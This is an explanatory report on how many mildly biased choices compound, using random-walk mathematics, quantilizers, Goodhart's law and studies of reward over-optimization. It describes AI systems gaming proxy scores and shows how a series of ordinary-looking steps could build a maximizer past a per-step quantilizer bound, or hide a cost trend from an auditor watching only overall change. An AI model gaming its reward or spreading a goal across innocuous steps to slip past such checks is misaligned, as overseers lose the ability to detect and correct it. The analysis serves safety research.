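# When Many Weakly Biased Choices Add Up: Drift and Diffusion in Compounded Optimization

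## The question and the two ways a sum can grow

Compounded optimization is the accumulated effect of many choices that each lean slightly toward some objective. For example, a breeder might keep the slightly heavier hens every spring, or an AI assistant might pick the better of two drafts ten thousand times in a row. No single choice is extreme. The question is whether ten thousand such choices can together change the world as much as one extreme choice would, and whether they must all have the same objective to do so.

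Much of the work on AI safety treats strong optimization as a danger and weak optimization as a partial remedy. If weak choices can add up to a strong push, weak optimization offers less protection. How much less depends on the elementary probability of random walks (paths made of many small random steps).

### Why a chooser might stop short of the best option

Nearly every objective that a machine can score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people really want. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes developers who want good answers from a language model but cannot observe goodness directly, so they train the model on a score that draws on human ratings, labels from other AI systems or automatic checks. Early in training, the score tracks real quality. Strong optimization then moves the model toward unusual answers, which are rare in the data behind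 the score, and the score stops tracking quality. This failure is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. By default, a model gives answer A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because C triggers a spurious feature that raises its score. Over the model's ordinary output, the proxy looks excellent, with a correlation to true acceptability of just under 0.9. But a maximizer of the proxy score always picks C, which lowers average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.4.

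Mild optimization means choosing an option that does well on an objective without searching for the very best one. The wiki entry *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI system whose task is to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. A threshold alone does not ensure this, because the rule "accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of a pink car" also allows a plan that uses enormous resources to reach 99.999999%.

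Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the idea precise. Her quantilizer ranks options by an objective and picks at random from the top fraction q. Each option has a probability from some base distribution, such as how likely a person would be to take that action, so an option that is very rare in the base stays fairly rare after the selection. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a similar intuition, that a random pick from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple is very likely safe. Taylor proved, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports, that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most ten times the expected cost of drawing from the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times.

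For the three answers above, with the model's ordinary output as the base and q = 0.5, the top half by proxy score consists of all of C's 2% and most of A's 49%. The quantilizer therefore picks C only 4% of the time, and average acceptability rises to 0.88, which is higher than for either the maximizer or the untouched model. Selecting more strongly, at q = 0.1, raises C's share to 20% and lowers the average to 0.80.

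Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a general version that they call Goldilocks' Law. In their model, a sufficiently capable maximizer does worse than a blindly chosen policy unless its proxy carries an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants. But however tightly that information is limited, some proxy, optimized to some limited degree, beats the blind policy. This is an existence result, so it doesn't help a designer find the right degree.

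Experiments show the same rise and fall. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) recount the 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that true reward climbs as training moves a model away from its starting behaviour, then stalls or declines. The usual practice is therefore to cap that distance. In their own experiments, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the human judge. They trained much smaller proxies on up to 300,000 of its comparisons, then used each proxy to select the highest-scoring of as many as 8,192 answers. The highest achievable true reward grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, the amount of optimization that the data can support grows only as the logarithm, so each doubling of the data adds the same small amount. Because more data helps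 so slowly, limiting optimization looks attractive.

Mild optimization can also fail. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) computes exact results for a case with five possible outputs. If the proxy overrates rare, bad outputs, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls under strong optimization. If the proxy's largest error is on an output that is already common, true reward falls from the start, and even a method with a bounded budget ends at about 0.04. So mild optimization protects against errors on rare outputs but does little about errors on common ones.

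How strictly one can safely select on a proxy depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), a proxy with normally distributed errors loses its value only slowly as selection gets stricter, whereas fat-tailed errors, such as those that follow a power law, can make its correlation with the goal negative. With fat-tailed errors, the paper suggests, a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 may mislead when selection is stricter than the top 49%, and safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

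All of this concerns one choice, or one round of training. A system that works for months makes many choices, and Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make over-optimization worse. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and the factor of ten that bounds a single choice does not carry over unchanged to a series. There is also reason to doubt that mildness removes the problem at its source. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law that tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization. In the lowest, selection for error, even a very mild preference for high scores partly selects for whatever inflated them.

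With compounding, every choice can be exactly as mild as its designer intended, and there may be no identifiable moment when something strong appears. *Mild optimization* emphasizes a more familiar risk, that a mild system builds a maximizer because that may be an easy way to get the job done. In that case, the maximizer does appear at an identifiable moment.

### The arithmetic of a slightly biased coin

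A marker starts at zero on a number line, and each toss of a coin moves it one place up for heads or one place down for tails. The marker's path is a random walk. Each move is a step, which is the change that one choice makes to the quantity being tracked. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the marker is typically about 100 places from zero, and it is as likely to be below zero as above.

Now let the coin land heads 51% of the time. The average step is 0.51 − 0.49 = +0.02, far too little for anyone to notice in a few dozen tosses. Over a longer run the totals look like this:

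| Tosses | Mean total | Typical spread | Chance that the total is above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +2 | 10 | 54% |
| 2,500 | +50 | 50 | 84% |
| 10,000 | +200 | 100 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | +20,000 | 1,000 | almost certain |

After 100 tosses the bias is invisible under the noise. After 10,000 it decides the sign of the total nearly every time, although the coin is exactly the same coin. (At 2,500 tosses the two are equal, a point that gets the name crossover count.)

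The reason is that means and spreads add by different rules. The total is S = X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ, where each step has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Means add even when the steps are dependent, so the mean of S is nμ.

The spread takes one more line of algebra. Let dᵢ = Xᵢ − μ be the amount by which step i departs from its mean. The variance of S is the average of (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)², and this square expands into two kinds of terms:

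- n squares, dᵢ², each of which averages σ²;
- n(n − 1) cross products, dᵢdⱼ, each of which averages zero if the steps are unrelated, because the positive and negative products balance.

The variance is therefore nσ², which grows in proportion to n, and the spread, its square root, is σ√n. Taking a hundred times as many steps multiplies the mean by 100 but the spread by only 10. For the coin, σ² = 1 − 0.02² = 0.9996, so σ is effectively 1.

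The derivation of the spread depends heavily on the steps being unrelated. Squaring the sum of 10,000 steps produces 10,000 squares and nearly 100 million cross products, so even a slight tendency for the cross products to be positive can outweigh everything else.

Real choices change many things at once, so each step is better pictured as an arrow in a space of many dimensions than as a move along a line. As on a line, the squared length of the sum is a set of squares plus a set of cross products. A cross product is now positive when two arrows point in similar directions, negative when they oppose each other and zero when they are perpendicular. Ten thousand arrows of length 1 in unrelated directions, with no direction favoured overall, end up about 100 from the start, while ten thousand identical arrows end up 10,000 away. Choices with unrelated aims therefore do add up to something, but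 ten thousand of them get about as far as a hundred that all point the same way.

### What "drift" means

In the mathematics of random walks, drift is the part of the total that comes from a bias the steps share. This part, nμ above, grows in proportion to the number of steps. Diffusion is the part that comes from unrelated variation, and its typical size is σ√n. The rest of this report uses both words in these senses.

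Other fields use "drift" differently, which can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Geneticists use it for the random change in gene frequencies from one generation to the next in a finite population, which is a kind of diffusion; the steady push comes from natural selection. Writers on AI often use it for any gradual departure from a goal. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), for instance, equates Goodhart's law with the observation that an optimized proxy "drifts from the true objective". Such a departure could come from a shared bias, accumulated noise, or both. The word "drift" alone doesn't distinguish these causes, and bias and noise call for very different forecasts of the next ten thousand steps.

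### Two intuitions that pull apart

In a long series of mild choices, unrelated pushes mostly cancel. An assistant that helps thousands of people with thousands of separate purposes nudges the world in thousands of directions, and it would be odd to treat those nudges as a plan. By the square-root law, the total after 10,000 steps with no common bias is about 1% of what it would be if every step went the same way, and that percentage keeps shrinking as the series gets longer. The total itself keeps growing, but in a direction no one could have predicted, so it is a poor way to pursue a goal.

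A tiny common push eventually outweighs random variation, but this can take a very large number of choices. The ratio of drift to diffusion is nμ/(σ√n), or √n · μ/σ, which grows in size without limit for any nonzero μ. Choices by the same system share influences such as the training data and the scoring rule, so their average is very unlikely to be exactly zero in every direction. But if the coin lands heads 50.01% of the time, drift takes about 25 million tosses to equal diffusion. After 10,000 tosses the expected total is +2 and the spread is 100, so the bias has little effect on where a series of that length ends up.

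So people who hold these two views can agree on the mathematics and still disagree about how large the common part of a step is relative to the rest, and about how long the series runs. Knowing that each choice is mild isn't enough to determine either quantity.

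## Turning a mild choice into a step of known size

When an AI assistant picks one plan over another, it changes many quantities at once, such as the money it spends, the number of accounts it can log in to and the time its user waits for a reply. A step has a size only in a particular quantity, so the procedure starts by naming one and giving it a unit. "Dollars under the system's control" and "kilograms of solvent released" both work, but "influence" doesn't until someone decides how to count it. It is safer to name the quantity before looking at what the system has done, because among hundreds of quantities a few will have moved a long way by chance.

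Next, picture the options open to the chooser at one moment. Each has a score on the chooser's objective and an effect on the tracked quantity, and the effects vary from option to option with a standard deviation σ. A chooser that ignored the scores would, on average, change the quantity by the average effect. A chooser that favours high scores changes it by a different amount, and the difference is

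shift = r × i × σ

Here r is the correlation between score and effect, and i is the selection intensity, the number of standard deviations by which the chooser raises the average score.

The derivation assumes only that effects rise or fall linearly with scores. When both are measured in standard deviations, the best-fitting line has slope r, so options that score one standard deviation above average have effects that average r standard deviations above average. If the chosen options score i standard deviations above average, their effects average r × i standard deviations above average, and multiplying by σ converts this to dollars or kilograms. A negative r gives a downward shift. The shift excludes what would be spent without optimization, such as the $30 cost of an ordinary plan.

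### Where the formula comes from

Animal breeders have long used a version of this formula. When a breeder selects the heavier birds in a flock as parents, the breeder's equation, R = h²S, predicts how much heavier the next generation will be. R is that gain in average weight, S is the difference between the parents' average weight and the flock's, and h², the heritability, is the share of the variation in weight that comes from genetic effects parents pass on.

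LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* also derives the equation from a straight line that predicts an offspring's trait from the average of its two parents. The line's slope is h², so if the chosen parents average S above the flock's average, their offspring average h²S above it. Iowa State University's *Selection Response* rewrites S as i times the trait's standard deviation, and credits Lush with defining genetic gain in 1940.

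Suppose a farmer breeds only the heavier half of a flock whose weights have a standard deviation of 200 grams and a heritability of 0.4. The parents weigh on average 160 grams more than the flock's mean, and their chicks grow up to average 64 grams more than it.

The formula r × i × σ gives the same 64 grams. The breeder scores each bird by its weight but wants to change its breeding value, the part of the weight that it can pass on. The correlation between the two is h, or 0.63, and breeding values have a standard deviation of h × 200, or about 126 grams, so the formula gives 0.63 × 0.80 × 126, or about 64. When an AI system chooses between plans, only the correlation carries over, not heredity, because the chosen plan has its effect directly.

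### How much a choice selects

Breeders divide S by the standard deviation because, as the geneticist Bruce Walsh (2016) points out, S alone is a poor guide when comparing selection on different traits or in different populations. For example, keeping hens 100 grams heavier than average is much stronger selection in a uniform flock than in a varied one.

If scores follow a normal distribution and the breeder keeps many animals, i depends only on the fraction kept (Walsh 2013). It equals the height of the normal curve at the cutoff divided by that fraction. For the top half, i is 0.399/0.5, or 0.80. For the better of two random options, i is 1/√π, or 0.56. This is lower because both options come from the bottom half a quarter of the time.

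| Rule for choosing | i | Shift if r = 0.05 | r needed for a shift of 0.04σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of two | 0.56 | 0.028σ | 0.071 |
| Random pick from top half | 0.80 | 0.040σ | 0.050 |
| Random pick from top tenth | 1.76 | 0.088σ | 0.023 |
| Random pick from top hundredth | 2.67 | 0.133σ | 0.015 |
| Random pick from top millionth | 4.95 | 0.247σ | 0.008 |

Suppose that an assistant picks plans from the top half by expected user satisfaction, and that we track how much it spends on computing. Plans differ in cost with a standard deviation σ of $10, and higher-scoring plans tend to cost slightly more, with r = 0.05. Each choice then adds 0.05 × 0.80 × $10, or 40 cents, to the expected bill, which few people would notice. The score accounts for a quarter of one percent of the variance in cost, and if costs are also normally distributed, the chosen plan costs more than the median plan 51.6%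 of the time. The standard deviation of the chosen plan's cost stays within 0.1% of $10. Each step therefore has an extra mean of 0.04σ and a standard deviation of about σ, and these two numbers determine when the summed shifts exceed the noise.

The table also shows that, for normally distributed scores, choosing from the top millionth instead of the top half is 500,000 times as strict but moves the score only about six times as far. Seven top-half choices with the same objective and the same kind of options therefore move the expected total further than a single one-in-a-million choice does.

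### Strictness and correlation trade off

Only the product r × i enters the formula, so stronger selection has the same effect as a better-correlated objective. Selecting the top 1% with r = 0.015 moves the tracked quantity as far on average as selecting the top half with r = 0.05. An observer who sees only the average shift cannot tell which system produced it.

In practice, the correlation r varies much more than i. Between the best of two and the top millionth, i changes by a factor of about nine, while r can easily be 0.001 or 0.5. Halving r halves the shift, but to get the same reduction by relaxing the choice alone, a designer would have to go from the top 1% to the top 22%. A good estimate of r is therefore usually more useful for forecasting a long series than a precise value of q.

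The formula r × i × σ works only where the straight-line relation holds. The three-answer example from the previous section shows this, with true acceptability as the tracked quantity. Over the model's ordinary output, r is 0.88 and σ is 0.156. With q = 0.5, the formula predicts a gain in acceptability of 0.135, and the actual gain is 0.137. With q = 0.1, it predicts 0.141, but the gain is only 0.057. For the maximizer, it predicts a gain of 0.17, but acceptability falls by 0.34. The correlation comes almost entirely from the two common answers, A and B, while strict selection favors the rare answer C, where the relation reverses. The formula is therefore suited to mild choices, since a correlation measured over ordinary options may not hold for extreme ones.

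### What a quantilizer guarantees

Taylor showed that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, and this limit requires no correlation. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains why. Options that score above the cutoff get their base probability divided by q. The option at the cutoff gets the remaining probability, which is never more than its own base probability divided by q. So no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was.

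If each option has a cost that is never negative, the expected cost is the sum of each option's probability times its cost. No probability has grown by more than a factor of 1/q, so the expected cost hasn't either. The proof doesn't depend on what the cost is or how it relates to the score. MIRI adds that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this kind of cost limit. If a strategy made some option more than 1/q times as likely, and only that option had a nonzero cost, the expected cost would exceed the limit.

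*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a mathematical post on choosers that randomize, describes quantilizing as the best response for an agent whose only belief about its objective's errors is that they are small on average over the base distribution. The errors could be concentrated on exactly the options that look best, so the agent spreads its choice across options. A commenter objects that most of the difficulty lies in securing that belief.

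Suppose the proxy omits only harms, which average k under the base distribution. Carey's statement of Taylor's theorem then guarantees that true performance is at least the average proxy score minus k/q. Tightening q from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the average of a normally distributed score by 0.96 standard deviations, but it also raises the worst-case loss from 2k to 10k. Stricter selection therefore improves the worst case only if the average score rises by more than 8k. If the proxy can omit unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms, Carey proves that only exact imitation of the base keeps any guarantee. A rare, hugely beneficial action can offset an equally large harm in the base average, and selection may keep the harm and drop the benefit.

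Carey also tried quantilizers on a simulated car, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a proxy that could be gamed. In all three, the quantilizers beat reinforcement-learning systems trained to maximize the proxy. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better on the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee, yet it wasn't the one where they did best.

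### The guarantee over a hundred choices

Suppose a quantilizer makes n independent choices. Each option is at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The probability of a series of choices is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so it is at most (1/q)ⁿ times its base value. The same limit applies to the expected cost of the whole series. For q = 1/2 and n = 100, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Even with q = 0.9, where the quantilizer avoids only the worst tenth of its options, the limit is nearly 38,000 after 100 choices.

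A series can reach this limit. Suppose a disaster happens only if all 100 choices land in the top halves of their rankings. Random choices would produce it in about one series out of 10³⁰, while the top-half quantilizer would produce it every time. But the example requires the selection at every step to favor the same harm, and the harm to depend on all 100 steps.

At the other extreme, suppose each choice does separate harm and the total harm is the sum. Expected harms add, so if each is at most double its base value, the expected total is too, however long the series.

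Most harms of interest lie between these cases, and for them a measured correlation is more useful than a worst-case assumption. Suppose a harm occurs if the tracked total ends more than 40σ above zero after 100 choices, and that effects are normally distributed with mean zero in the base. The total of 100 unselected steps has a spread of 10σ, so the chance of harm is about 1 in 32,000. Top-half choices with r = 0.05 raise the expected total to 4σ and the chance to about 1 in 6,400, five times the base value. With r = 1, the expected total is 80σ and the harm is nearly certain. The worst-case factor is 10³⁰ for any r, and multiplying the base chance by it gives a bound far above 1, which doesn't limit the probability of this harm at all.

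The worst case still matters. In response to the worry that a mild system will build a maximizer, MIRI argues that a quantilizer avoids doing so if the act is bizarre under its base distribution. But if building one takes 30 separate actions, each ordinary and in the top half by score, selection could make the whole sequence up to a billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution, without any single action looking bizarre.

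One remedy is to quantilize once, over entire series. Carey's theory treats multi-step tasks this way, choosing among complete policies (rules for acting in every situation). The factor then stays at 1/q for the whole series. Picking once from the top tenth of 100-step series gives a factor of 10 and raises the total score by 17.5 standard deviations of a single step. To keep the overall factor at 10 with 100 separate choices, each choice could discard only the worst 2.3% of its options, which would raise the total score by about 5.5 of the same standard deviations. Quantilizing once works only if someone can score a whole series before it begins.

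Little has been published on repeated quantilization. Carey cites Everitt and colleagues (2017) for an analysis of ergodic multi-step problems, roughly those in which no mistake permanently closes off part of the world. In the discussion of *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, one commenter proposes sampling each action given the earlier ones, and another asks, without answering, whether quantilizing at every step matches a single worst-case choice over the whole episode. For independent steps with additive scores, the two procedures can differ a good deal, as the figures of 5.5 and 17.5 show.

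### What has to hold for the steps to add

Multiplying one shift by the number of choices requires three conditions beyond a straight-line relation. First, effects must be additive, so that the hundredth $10 purchase changes the total by as much as the first. This condition fails when harms depend on combinations, such as two security holes that are dangerous only together.

The options must also stay similar, with the same r, i and σ each time. In breeding, according to *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, the response to selection is reasonably predictable in many settings for a single generation but much less so over several, because selection changes gene frequencies and therefore the genetic variation available to the next round. The lecture notes *Quant. Gen. IV* treat the variance as constant only when selection is not too strong. Similarly, an assistant that has already moved its user's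 files to one cloud provider will have different plans to choose from next month.

Finally, the running total must not affect later steps. As the computing bill climbs, a user may set a spending cap, which pushes the total back down, or may get used to higher bills and approve more expensive plans, which pushes it further up.

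## How small a shared component can be and still dominate

When effects add and the options stay similar, drift after n steps is nμ and diffusion is σ√n. Setting these equal and dividing both sides by √n gives √n = σ/μ, so the crossover count is

n* = (σ/μ)²

In the computing-bill example, where r is 0.05, each top-half choice adds about 0.0399σ to the expected bill, so n* is about 628. If σ is $10, 628 choices add an expected $250, and the random spread of the total is also $250.

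Because n* is inversely proportional to μ², a shift half as large takes four times as many steps to show. Reducing the correlation from 0.05 to 0.005 raises n* from 628 to about 63,000.

Past the crossover, what matters is how far drift has outrun diffusion. The drift-to-spread ratio is

z = nμ / (σ√n) = √n × μ/σ = √(n/n*)

The value of z reaches 1 at n*, 2 at 4n* and 10 at 100n*. After 10,000 choices, the assistant's z is √(10,000/628), or about 4, with an expected extra cost of $4,000 and a spread of $1,000.

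Since μ/σ is r × i, z also equals r × i × √n. Investment managers use nearly the same equation. *Quant 4.0* (2023) presents it as Richard Grinold and Ronald Kahn's "fundamental law of active management," in which a manager's return above a benchmark, divided by its volatility, equals the correlation between forecasts and results times the square root of the number of independent decisions in a year. A manager whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.05 with results needs 400 independent bets a year for a ratio of 1. *Quant 4.0* warns that the two factors usually aren't independent of each other, because a manager who lowers the standard for a trade to trade more often also acts on worse forecasts.

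### Why z measures the strength of optimization

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization by how unlikely an unoptimized process would be to produce an outcome at least as good. The measure is expressed in bits, and each bit halves the probability, so an outcome that chance would match or beat one time in 1,024 shows 10 bits of optimization.

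The unoptimized total of many steps is close to normally distributed, so the ratio z gives the probability that a total at least z spreads above average would arise without selection. For the assistant's expected bill, that probability is about 1 in 30,000, or 15 bits. The same average bill would result from a single, much stricter selection, a random pick from the most expensive 1 in 11,000 of all unoptimized series of 10,000 plans.

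A large z doesn't imply that anything aims at the result. Yudkowsky points out that if a coin always lands heads, we don't need to say it wants heads, because the simpler description predicts just as well. The assistant here selects for satisfaction, and the bill rises as a side effect.

A large z also doesn't imply a large effect, because z measures only how reliably the selection moved the total cost, not how many dollars it added. Ordinary plans cost $30 each, so 10,000 of them cost $300,000, and the extra $4,000 is a rise of 1.3%. An assistant that ignored satisfaction would be extremely unlikely to produce such a bill, but a finance department might still not care about an increase of that size.

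The more serious difficulty is choosing an unoptimized process for comparison. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, makes this default distribution part of its setup, and a commenter on the review argues that finding the right default is essentially the whole problem. For example, getting a taco is remarkable in a desert but not in Berkeley. For a series of choices, a natural default is to keep the same options in the same order and pick randomly at each step. But if the list of options is already skewed toward expensive plans, the default has the same skew, so z doesn't measure it.

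### How much of the selection reaches the total

We can convert the same ratio into information in a second way and compare the result with the amount of selection that went into the series. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new probability distribution is from an old one. It is the logarithm of each outcome's new probability divided by its old probability, averaged over the new distribution. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

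Measured in natural spreads (the spreads of the unoptimized total), the unoptimized bill follows a normal curve centred on zero and the optimized bill follows almost the same curve centred on z. At a point x, the logarithm of the ratio between the curves is zx − z²/2. Under the optimized curve x averages z, so the whole expression averages z² − z²/2, or

information in the total = z²/2 nats

For the assistant, that is about 8 nats, or 11.5 bits. Yudkowsky's measure gave 15 bits because it corresponds to guaranteeing that every total is at least as high as the expected one. Moving only the average takes fewer bits, since some totals can fall short.

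Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that if a quantity's tails before optimization are no fatter than a normal distribution's, no method can shift its average by more than √(2σ² × KL). A shift of z spreads therefore requires at least z²/2 nats of KL divergence. Fatter tails would allow larger shifts. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) applies the same square-root limit to a softened form of picking the best of N answers.

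Picking from the top half of the options doubles the probability of each option in that half, which takes exactly one bit of selection. The 10,000 choices therefore take 10,000 bits, of which only 11.5, about a tenth of one percent, show up in the computing bill.

Raising total satisfaction, which the assistant does select for, to 80 natural spreads above its unoptimized average takes about 4,600 of the roughly 10,000 bits of selection. The other 5,400 or so go into restrictions that a high total doesn't need, because the rule requires every plan to beat the median, while a high total requires only that most of them do.

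For the same number of bits, a long series of very mild choices moves a total further than a shorter series of stricter ones. By Mroueh's formula, picking the better of two random options uses log 2 − 1/2, or 0.19 nats (0.28 bits). Each such choice shifts the score less, so the assistant would need 20,000 of them instead of 10,000 to reach the same z, but together they use only about 5,600 bits. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* describes a similar trade-off under natural selection, where stronger selection accumulates more information but does so less efficiently, because much of the selection shapes the route and not the outcome.

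### When the objectives are unrelated

So far the correlation has been the same at every step. Now suppose each choice serves a different objective, whose correlation with cost is random, with mean zero and spread s. Some users want things that need more computing, others want things that need less, and neither kind is more common.

A choice whose objective has correlation rⱼ shifts the expected bill by rⱼ × i × σ. The sum of these shifts is iσ(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ). The correlations are unrelated and average zero, so their sum is itself a random walk with a typical size of s√n, and the summed pull is typically i × s × σ√n. The natural spread of the bill is σ√n. Dividing one by the other leaves

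typical pull = i × s natural spreads

and n has dropped out. With s = 0.05 and top-half choices, the pull is typically 0.04 natural spreads after 100 choices, and it is still 0.04 after a million. In dollars it does grow, to about $40 after 10,000 choices, but the random spread by then is $1,000.

For top-half choices, the effects on cost can cancel completely. This happens if a correlation of +0.05 is as likely as one of −0.05, and likewise for every other value. Picking from the top half with a correlation of −0.05 has the same effect on cost as picking from the bottom half with +0.05. In effect, half the steps therefore draw from the top and half from the bottom, and together they reproduce the ordinary distribution of costs. An observer who sees only the costs, and not the objectives, cannot tell this series from one without any selection, even though each choice applied a full bit of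 selection.

The result depends on a fresh correlation at every step. If the assistant draws one objective at random and keeps it for all 10,000 choices, its accidental correlation with cost recurs every time, and z is typically about 4 in either direction. Accidental correlations of this size are common. When plans can differ in 400 independent and equally important ways, an objective that rewards a random mixture of them typically has a correlation of 1/√400, or 0.05, with any one. An objective unrelated to computing costs can therefore move the bill as reliably as one designed to do so, provided the assistant keeps it for every choice instead of drawing a new one each time.

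Most real series will lie between these cases, with correlations that vary around a small but nonzero mean m. The mean contributes i × m × √n natural spreads, while the variation contributes about i × s regardless of n. With m = 0.005 and s = 0.05, the two contributions are equal after 100 choices. After 10,000, the mean contributes 0.4 natural spreads and the variation about 0.04. Forecasting a long series therefore depends mainly on knowing the average correlation, even when individual correlations are ten times as large.

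Finance has a related result. *Turnover-Adjusted Information Ratio* (2021) reports that Qian and Hua revised the fundamental law of active management because the correlation between a stock-picking model's forecasts and returns changes over time. In their version, a manager's information ratio is the average correlation divided by the correlation's volatility, so if the average is zero, the ratio is zero no matter how many bets the manager makes. Correlations that fade or come in clusters fall between the cases of a fixed objective and unrelated objectives, and their effect has to be calculated separately.

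### Steps in many dimensions

For choices that change many things at once, let each step again be an arrow of length 1, and let a be the average length of its part along a direction common to all steps. Loosley, O’Brien and colleagues (2015), in *Describing Directional Cell Migration with a Characteristic Directionality Time*, give the expected squared distance from the start for a cell that crawls toward a chemical signal. For arrows of length 1 their formula becomes

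n + n(n − 1)a² = n²a² + n(1 − a²)

The left side is the sum of squares and cross products from the derivation of the square-root law. Each of the n squares is 1, and each of the n(n − 1) cross products averages a², because two different arrows share only the common direction. The right side regroups the same terms into drift squared plus diffusion squared. Drift and diffusion are equal when n = (1 − a²)/a², which is very nearly 1/a².

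A shared component that makes up 10% of each step's length (a = 0.1) therefore dominates after about 100 steps, and one that makes up 1% (a = 0.01) dominates after about 10,000. The individual steps don't look aligned. They point 84 degrees away from the common direction when a = 0.1 and 89.4 degrees away when a = 0.01, so they are almost perpendicular to it. The average similarity between two steps is a², which is 0.01 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second.

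The change from random to directed movement is gradual. On a log-log plot of expected squared distance against the number of steps, the slope is 1 for a purely random walk and 2 for a purely directed one. Loosley and colleagues define the directionality time as the time at which the slope reaches 1.5. By their formula, the slope is 1.1 at one-ninth of that time and 1.9 at nine times it. For a = 0.1, the walk therefore changes from nearly random to nearly directed between about 11 and 900 steps.

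Unequal step lengths delay the crossover because a few long steps add a great deal to the sum of squared lengths. A cell that is equally likely to turn at any moment makes straight runs of widely varying length. By Loosley and colleagues' result, its crossover comes after about 2/a² runs, where a is now the average alignment of a run. The estimate needs a similar correction for a series in which a few decisions have far larger effects than the rest.

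### Far from the start, or far in one direction

The threshold of 1/a² applies to total distance, which includes noise in every direction. Often only one direction matters. If an assistant overspends a budget, that is a problem regardless of what else it has changed, and noise in the length of its emails doesn't make the overspending harder for an accountant to detect.

If the noise spreads evenly over d dimensions, only 1/d of its variance lies along the common direction. After n steps the noise along that direction is about √(n/d), while drift is still na. They are equal at about

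n = 1/(d × a²)

which is d times sooner. With a = 0.01 and 100 dimensions, drift dominates along its own direction after about 100 steps, although it takes 10,000 to dominate the total distance.

*Analytical results on the Beauchemin model of lymphocyte migration*, a mathematical treatment of how immune cells move, gives the general reason. If the steps are uncorrelated between dimensions, a walk in d dimensions behaves like d separate walks along a line. Noise in the other 99 dimensions therefore doesn't add to the noise along the shared one.

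The computing bill shows how far apart the two thresholds can be. Suppose each choice also changes 99 other quantities, all unrelated and unbiased, and each measured in its own single-step standard deviations. After 10,000 choices, the bill is 400 single-step standard deviations above its default, which is four times its own random spread. But the random distance over all 100 quantities is about 1,000, and the drift in the bill lengthens the total by only 8%. An auditor who tracked only overall change would see what looks like a random walk and miss the clear trend in the bill. The bill's drift exceeds its own noise after 628 choices, but would need about 63,000 to exceed the combined noise in all 100 quantities.

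The one-direction threshold is the right one for judging a specific harm. The total-distance threshold is relevant to the worry that the world as a whole might end up somewhere unfamiliar, and there diffusion matters as much as drift.

### What reaches a harmful level first

A long series may do its damage before n*. Suppose that harm begins when the tracked total first gets a distance L above its default, say when overspending reaches a limit that halts a project. Drift alone covers that distance in L/μ steps, and diffusion typically covers it in about (L/σ)² steps. The two are equal when

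L = σ²/μ

Diffusion is faster than drift up to that distance and slower beyond it. For the assistant, that distance is $250, which is also how far drift goes in n* steps.

Physicists express the comparison as the Péclet number, the ratio of the rate at which a steady current carries something along to the rate at which random motion does. *Péclet number governs transition to acceleratory restart in drift-diffusion* (Ray, Mondal and Reuveni, 2018) defines it as LV/2D, where V is the drift velocity and D is the diffusion coefficient. For a series of choices, V is μ and D is σ²/2, so the Péclet number is Lμ/σ², which equals 1 when L = σ²/μ.

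The average time to first arrival is L/μ on both sides of the line, since σ cancels out, but it is much less informative below the line. Ray and colleagues show that the ratio of the arrival time's standard deviation to its average is one over the square root of the Péclet number. For a limit of $2,500, the Péclet number is 10, and arrival takes 6,250 choices on average, with a standard deviation of 32% of that. For a limit of $100, the Péclet number is 0.4, and arrival takes 250 choices on average, with a standard deviation of about 400. If the walk is treated as continuous, half of all series arrive within about 115 choices, and a minority that first wander far below the default pull the average up. *Trajectory-to-trajectory fluctuations in first-passage phenomena in bounded domains* (2013) likewise reports that the average arrival time can be a useful guide at large Péclet numbers but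 not at small ones. *Dating a random walk* (2013) estimates how long a walk has lasted from its current position, and finds that very large displacements come mostly from drift.

Ray and colleagues' main result is that the Péclet number determines whether occasionally resetting a walk to its starting point can make it arrive sooner on average. Above a Péclet number of 1, resets only delay arrival, because they discard progress. Below 1, resets at the right rate bring the average arrival forward by returning walks that have wandered in the wrong direction to the start. With the $100 limit, their formula implies that resetting the total at random, about once every 120 choices, would cut the average from 250 choices to about 190. Very frequent resets delay arrival in either case. Periodic resets are therefore a reasonable protection against slow drift toward a distant limit, but when the limit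 is near, a badly chosen interval can make the total reach it sooner.

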